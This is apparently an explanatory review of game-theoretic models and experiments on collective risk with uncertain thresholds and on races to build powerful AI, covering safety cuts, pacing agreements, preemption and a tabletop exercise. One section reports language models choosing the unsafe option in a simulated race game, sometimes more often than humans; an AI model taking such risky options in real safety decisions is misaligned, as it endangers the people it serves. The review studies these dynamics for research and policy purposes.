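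Uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports an experiment in which not knowing the threshold left contributions unchanged when players' efforts added up. It did more harm in weakest-link games, where nobody can make up for another player's low contribution. Non-binding pledges helped in both types of game. The model allows for such differences because the dividing line depends on how much players stand to lose. If the loss in the chip game were €100 instead of €15, buying costly chips could pay even with a range of 100.

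An uncertain threshold also seems to be better for cooperation than none. Barrett and Dannenberg found that players contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the damage was only gradual (cited in Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*).

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as the threshold gets closer. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down, and researchers hope to use it as an early warning. But players in the chip game knew the range from the start and acted only once, while a real warning would reach governments that had already spent years doing too little.

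Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. As in Milinski's game, each player had $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds, but these players could also make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it to either $84–156 or $108–132.

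The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent with a known threshold, 42 percent with an uncertain one, 38 percent after the wide warning and 61 percent after the narrow one. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each treatment, its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. The share of groups that gave enough to meet a $120 threshold was 90, 30, 40 and 70 percent, in the same order.

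The groups with an uncertain threshold did much better than those in the chip game, whose chance of success was close to zero. Playing over several rounds may have helped, since players could see whether others were keeping their word. The range of possible thresholds also mattered, because it began at $0 and so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, whereas the first hundred chips had no effect on it.

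After the narrow warning, groups gave $124 on average. Another $8 would have made the average group completely safe, but only 20 percent of groups gave enough to be completely safe. The average is close to the equilibrium of about $125 in the researchers' model. Beyond that point, an extra dollar costs the giver more than the added safety is worth to them, even though the group as a whole would gain.

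A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants who played in groups of five and had 40 tokens each. A closer threshold meant that the group had to give more. All the groups that knew from the start that they needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64 percent of those that knew they needed 150 did. Success left each player with 20 tokens when the group needed 100 and 10 when it needed 150, compared with 4 if the group gave nothing, so players had much less to gain from cooperating when the threshold was closer.

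When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, 28 percent of groups contributed at least 150. Other groups were first told that it lay between 50 and 150, then learned at the halfway point that it lay in a much higher range. Of those told 135–165, 28 percent reached 150 tokens, and of those told 145–155, 36 percent did. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of the groups told 100–200 from the start. The warnings raised contributions, and every group that received the more precise one reached 100 tokens, the level it had originally expected to need. But a group that had given 50 tokens by halfway could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

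### From students to governments

The players in most of these experiments were students with a few tens of euros or dollars at stake. The online participants averaged about 40 years old, and uncertainty still reduced their success at the high threshold, so the effect isn't confined to students. But no experiment can show how a finance minister would respond to the threat of losing a tenth of national income. The percentages don't carry over to real dangers either, because they differ even between experiments. A range of 7 percent either side of the midpoint was too wide in the chip game, while 10 percent either side was narrow enough to raise contributions in the Australian one.

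In the chip game, the loss also falls on everyone equally and at once, which probably makes cooperation look too easy. The review by Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues includes an experiment in which 88 percent of groups succeeded when all players had the same wealth and faced the same risk, but 13 percent succeeded when the poorer players faced the greater risk. In another experiment, players stood to lose money they would otherwise receive later. Seventy percent of groups reached the threshold when the money was due the next day, 36 percent when it was due in seven weeks, and none when it would go into planting trees for the benefit of future generations.

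The lack of enforcement, by contrast, tends to make the experiments understate how well governments could cooperate. Players in the chip game met once, anonymously, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas governments deal with one another on trade, defence and much else. In a climate game without a threshold, also described in the review, players gave more when their contributions were public and others could reward them for it in a second game. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of what fear of a threshold can achieve by itself than of what governments will do.

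### Which dangers have a threshold that research can find

Clear cases of a known danger point are rare. Barrett's example is the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date, though not how much damage to expect, and organizations finished a great deal of repair work in time. Y2K is weak evidence for the model, since a bank that fixed its computers was mostly protecting itself. Disease eradication has a similarly exact target, zero cases, although reaching it means success instead of disaster.

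Other dangers probably have thresholds that are hard to locate. If debris in low orbit became dense enough, each collision would make further collisions more likely, until the orbit became unusable. Resistant bacteria outcompete the others once antibiotic use passes some level. A fish population can fall too low to recover, but nobody can count the fish directly, and boats may keep making good catches from the last large schools.

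For the polar ice sheets, Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Governments can agree on a single target, such as the 2°C they chose in Copenhagen in 2009, but an agreed target doesn't have the same effect as a known threshold. A government that doubts anything sudden will happen at 2.1°C has little reason to fear missing the target slightly.

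In the chip game, research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the buyer's return on a costly chip from €0.20 to €0.35, and narrowing it to 20 would raise the return to €0.80. Neither return would make buying worthwhile, but narrowing the range from 20 to 15 would change everyone's incentives. For a funder, whether research can get below the dividing line while there is still time to act therefore matters more than how much it reduces the uncertainty. The prospects look poor for climate, because early warnings can miss a threshold or falsely signal one, and they tend to come late. The same research can still help people prepare for a catastrophe they fail to prevent.

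Someone also has to pay for the research, and people can free ride on that too. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models players who can pay to learn where the threshold is. Costly information can help the group or backfire, depending on the risk and on how uncertain the threshold is. Knowing the threshold is never worth more to an individual than the cost of cooperating, however much the group has at stake. Sharing the information within a group makes cooperation possible at lower levels of risk. When players pass it along a network, the group does better even though fewer of them pay for it. Noise in what they pass along does little harm, but false information is harmful, especially when it starts with the best-connected players.

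Cheaper remedies can help players cooperate, just as a better-known threshold can. If the price of a costly chip fell from €1 to €0.20, the dividing line would move from 16 chips to 15 / (0.20 − 0.05) = 100, and the players could cooperate without learning more about the threshold. A penalty for not buying, like Montreal's trade restrictions, could have the same effect. Barrett jokingly suggests a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. He seriously advises looking for agreements that don't depend on anyone knowing the threshold, and preparing for crossing it.

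## How a race makes each competitor cut safety

How far competitors in a race cut safety depends on what they stand to win, how many rivals they have and what they know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model can be derived by hand, and it applies equally to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

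### A race between two teams

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability c between 0 and m and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The weight of capability, m, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if m is small, a reckless team can beat almost any careful one.

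The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Take two teams and m = 1.5, and suppose at first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/m. But its AI is now more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

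s = m / (en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With e = 1, s is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. With e = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. The more capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team wins with probability x/m. Lowering its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. This adds ε/((1 − s′)m) to its chance of winning. The gain and the cost balance when se/(1 − s′) = x, which gives

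s = x / (1 + e)

or, for n teams, x / (e(n − 1) + 1). A weak team cuts safety sharply, because it seldom wins and so seldom pays for the extra danger. The better of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 1/(1 + e). The risk is 50 percent with e = 1 and 33 percent with e = 0.5.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up must drop to s − Δ to match the leader. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if the lead is large enough. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to compete.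 Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 52 percent with e = 1 and 30 percent with e = 0.5.

| Risk of disaster (n = 2, m = 1.5) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 25% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone knows every capability | 52% | 30% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because the teams learn about one another. In the chip game, the players learned about the danger, which helped them cooperate. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities sets its safety for the average case. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a particular reason to cut safety. The order of the last two rows depends on enmity and on m, and other models rank the cases differently. For instance, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International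 Technology Races* that public information is often less risky than private information.

### What each assumption contributes

The weight of capability has the most predictable effect. In all three cases, a higher m means less risk, and as m approaches zero the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains a team little, though they think the technology largely fixes m. Lower enmity also reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Governments and companies can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

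More teams usually mean more risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and e = 1, the risk is 25 percent with two teams, 50 percent with three, and 70 percent with five. With more teams, each one wins less often, so its own recklessness harms it less often, but it gains as much as before from cutting safety.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and m = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 58 percent, but at m = 4 it lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. At m = 4, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

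The model shows that teams that all want to avoid disaster can still choose a high risk of one, even if none of them is stupid or malicious. Its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, that each team chooses its safety level once, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that they agree on how likely disaster is at a given level of safety.

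### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A competitor has two reasons to go faster than the group would want. It may win something by arriving first, and it bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much each reason contributes in a model of three AI labs. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its computing power into making its AI more capable.

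The hazard during this period is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers the hazard, so a lab that goes slowly knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

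The split comes from asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Waiting costs 0.25 percent of the final value, because money later is worth less than money now. If all the labs waited together, the month would be worthwhile provided it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so the month has to remove three times as much, 0.75 points. By waiting alone, the lab would also lose ground to its rivals, which adds another 7.5 points. In symbols, the hurdle is

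Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, it comes to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
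|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between the risk in a race and the risk under a common rule. But if the labs first have to count all the harm their own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the contest and the harm the labs don't bear multiply each other's effects. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and the harm the labs don't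 bear accounts for the larger share.

The model's inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and set κ to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule if an 18-month race were under way, but doesn't predict that such a race will happen.

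The results also depend heavily on how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's calibration, half of the usual learning would happen with no computing power devoted to it. If there were no learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. A rule that left labs 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research would nearly ban that research. The version with a 12-month limit on delay is easier to imagine but still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe.

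In this model, full publication would slow the labs as much as a common rule, which is surprising given the effect of information in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab would contribute a third of the shared research, so its extra work would bring its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before, while it would still bear a third of the added hazard. Each lab would then weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry does. But real labs publish late and withhold some findings, so part of the race remains, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

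### More competitors, or one careful one

With two labs instead of three, the race in Gan's model takes about 28 months and carries a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four, it takes about 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. These figures are for an industry whose total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab added its own hazard, labs might spend a smaller share on capability as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

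*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

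In their model, there is also a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but races anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they continue to build it. A rule that slowed everyone would free them from a race they would rather not be in, although they might also have less admirable reasons for wanting regulation.

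The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on the critical number. More resources always bring AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical number, they can also make AGI safer, because firms can spend on both speed and safety. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A government that subsidises AI firms or restricts their chips could therefore get the opposite of what it wants if it misjudges whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

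In at least one model, though, adding competitors beyond the second makes the players less reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are equilibria. The effect of an extra competitor seems to depend on whether it mainly takes a share of the prize or mainly adds to a danger that everyone fears.

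Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one lab slows down by itself, its rivals will slow down too, provided the lab can convince them it is committed. Gan is much less optimistic. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down when the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up when it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals there don't respond to a small cut.

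### Safety gains that racing takes back

In Gan's model, better safety research makes a race less dangerous, but labs respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 61 percent, the chance falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. An estimate of tractability that ignored this response would be too high by roughly a third to a half.

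Requiring more safety work has a similar result. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 54 percent. With the same share used for safety under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it would have to reduce risk through safety work, which is less effective without a common rule on speed.

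Racing can also more than cancel the gain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing for a decisive advantage from a dangerous technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states. Waiting has a benefit because a state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

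In one example, enmity between two states is fairly low and one state is ahead. Both states always deploy the most powerful version of the technology if each deployment carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait as well. So an invention that lowered the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent could lead both states to abandon caution and deploy the most powerful version, an effect economists call risk compensation.

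Further safety improvements help once the states are deploying everything they can, because they can't respond by deploying more. The states reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. The example assumes that the states settle on the safest possible equilibrium, but real governments could settle on a less safe one.

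The same model suggests that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is only slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an untested technology because that is its only chance of winning. The risk falls if it catches up. Between milder rivals, however, the race is safer while one has a clear lead.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival companies in a race. In each round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five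 rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For one who had chosen it half the time, the risk was half as high. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

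Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Participants' general taste for gambling didn't predict their choices either. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

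The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. A participant's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival played Unsafe as after a rival played Safe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs instead of reactions within them. In the planned regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the ratio for participants who had just played Safe themselves was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. For the same participants, a similar regression without those baselines gave a ratio of 1.9.

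The evidence that falling behind makes players take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That estimate was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the same estimates imply that each step ahead raised the odds by about 19 percent. Falling behind may have led careful players to take risks, but it doesn't seem to have done so for players already taking them.

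A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment tests the incentive created by the prize but leaves out the harm that competitors impose on others. It also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival and Unsafe paid more in every round anyway. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that warning competitors about larger risks will be enough to make them careful.

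### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-player game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the humans at 54 percent, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

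Players behaved differently despite similar averages. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Human players differed a good deal from one another, while most of the models kept to a few patterns.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect, contrary to what most of the theory predicts. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. Instructions that described the company's executive as fond of risk affected its choices more than the state of the race did, and they reversed the pattern, with GPT-5-nano choosing Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead.

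The models may not have understood the game. In one test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report the same test for the seven models it compares with humans. The results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in studies of races. They are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if a company let it make real decisions about safety.

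### Forty-three simulated futures

Experiments with two buttons leave out most of what a government or company could do in a race. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the future of AI, gives players much more freedom. Typically 8 to 12 people divide into four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams decide what AI research to pursue and take up to two actions of any kind, in secret if they like. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

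Companies generally ended up racing one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players stole one another's AI models and research. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. None of the formal models above includes that danger, because a competitor that falls behind in them can only cut corners or give up.

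Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Companies seldom cooperated on their own, and usually did so when a government nationalised them or drew them into a partnership. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another and often deceived each other.

The exercise is better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. Its findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and the game starts from conditions resembling a race, so their racing is weak evidence that real companies will race. The theft and the military strikes are more informative, because players came up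 with them without the game requiring them.

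## When a shared danger slows a race, and when it does not

A disaster that would destroy every competitor gives each of them a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason may not be enough. The racing labs in Gan's model count their own share of the harm and still accept a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Much depends on how a competitor expects its rival to respond if it slows down. Two models from 2026 lead to nearly opposite conclusions because their assumptions about the rival's response differ.

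### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold AI development to a speed that safety measures can match, without a government making them. They call this pacing. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate b.

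In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold and two firms start exactly at the threshold. If both slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)a of profit growth but regains (1 − g)b because its rival is slower too. Safety then costs each firm (1 − g)(a − b). A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)a.

The model's lower cutoff for the hazard is what a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival does too, and the higher cutoff is what it gives up by slowing down alone. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race, because safety isn't worth slowing down for even if both do it. Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

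With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so a hazard of 0.9 allows both outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh use a discount rate of 3 in this example. If that represents 10 percent a year, one unit of time is 30 years, and the hazard is about 3 percent a year. Each firm gives up 1.7 percentage points of annual profit growth if both slow down, and a firm that slows down alone gives up 3.3 points. Avoiding a 3 percent yearly chance of losing everything is worth the smaller loss but not the larger one.

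In reality, the hazard would probably rise as capabilities moved further ahead of safety. The model replaces this rising hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value to a firm. The same cutoffs then apply.

In AI, profits may respond to progress much faster than in this example. If a firm's own progress at full speed would double its profits every year, and g is still 0.5, racing remains an equilibrium until the chance of disaster reaches about 29 percent a year. But the firms in the model care only about lost profits, and owners who also wanted to avoid dying would be more willing to slow down.

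### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

When two firms are level, one that slows down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival carries the technology past the threshold anyway. A firm with a lead can gain some safe time by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or six years in the annual version.

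The leader gains from slowing down only if the rival does the same on arrival. If both firms race from then on, the leader's expected profits are 0.3396 times its initial annualised profit flow, measured in the model's units of time, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing, the figure is about 0.370.

Faster progress on safety makes this easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is too high for permanent racing to be an equilibrium. Gan's labs responded to better safety research by racing faster, which cancelled part of the gain. Here, better safety research raises a limit that firms can stay within, so staying within it slows them less. A funder who speeds up safety research might change how both firms behave if the extra progress lowers a cutoff below the hazard.

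Safety research can't always stop firms from racing. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, a small overshoot is barely dangerous, and racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

Starting late is also a problem, because a pause doesn't remove the danger from capabilities that already exist. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms above the threshold would wait for safety to catch up if that took less than about 0.12 units of time, or 3.7 years. If it took longer, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced themselves if they had started at the threshold.

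### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profit and danger. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then it races. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for the length of the delay, and it keeps the lead it gains because both firms race at full speed once the rival finds out.

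With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time, or 18 years, but at a hazard of 0.6 the limit is only 2.6 years. If every rate in the model were ten times as high, these limits would be 22 months and 3 months. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough for pacing to survive, and when it is above the higher cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the two cutoffs, outside evaluators who report on a lab's unreleased models could make pacing possible by shortening the delay.

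Trust matters as well as speed of detection. In a related model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

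### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan considers two countries that are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The first to deploy it wins the prize, but if the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 20, and each country would lose 100 in a disaster. A country that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. A country that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20. Both are losses, but going first is better by 6, so each country tries to. If each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the two figures would be −194 and −200, and going first would still be better by 6, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever country goes first.

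In general, if deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability p, and the loser gets nothing, a country prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than

I / p

but it can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − p)D) / p

where D is each country's loss from disaster. In the example, these values are 12.5 and 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, in which countries deploy at an expected loss. With a disaster ten times as costly, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 262.5.

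The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters, because a prize that comes with a disaster is worth nothing. If the AI had only a 50 percent chance of being safe, the countries in the example would gain nothing by going first. By the model's formula, a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", could therefore slow the race if it convinced both countries that their AI was less safe than they had thought. Tan nevertheless predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race.

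Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If each country believes that its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 16 when a disaster costs 100, and to 106 when it costs 1,000. Both countries can believe their own AI is safer, and the one that worries more about disaster has more reason to hurry.

Sharing the prize would help. If the loser received 40 percent of it in the original example, neither country would want to deploy first until the prize reached 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together. A penalty on unsafe deployment could have the same effect, but it would have to be twice D, and Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money against a global disaster.

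### What the rival does if you wait

The −20 figure for waiting assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. Tan acknowledges this, describing the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a rival may hold back as long as the other firm does.

Suppose we change Tan's example so that if one country waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting is then worth −20q, and going first is better only if q is above 70 percent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, q has to be above 97 percent. The size of the disaster matters again once the rival might wait, because each country needs less assurance that its rival will wait when the disaster would be worse.

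The two models may describe different stages of a race. Fudenberg and Koh cover a long period of development in which each firm can respond to the other, while Tan covers a single irreversible decision at the end. So restraint that held for years could still collapse when one side came close to winning outright.

### Whether restraint serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to keep to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Critics of a moratorium often say that no state would. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe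 is worth −C to both.

If the states are evenly matched and both pause, each still has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If luck plays a fairly small part in who wins, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how much worse catastrophe is than losing, divided by how much worse losing is than winning. This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, which makes a mutual pause stable. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if C is above 8.9.

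Doubling the amount of luck lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. If one state is ahead by slightly more than its rival could gain by racing, the leader will pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever the rival does. But the state behind will race while the leader pauses unless C is above 3.6.

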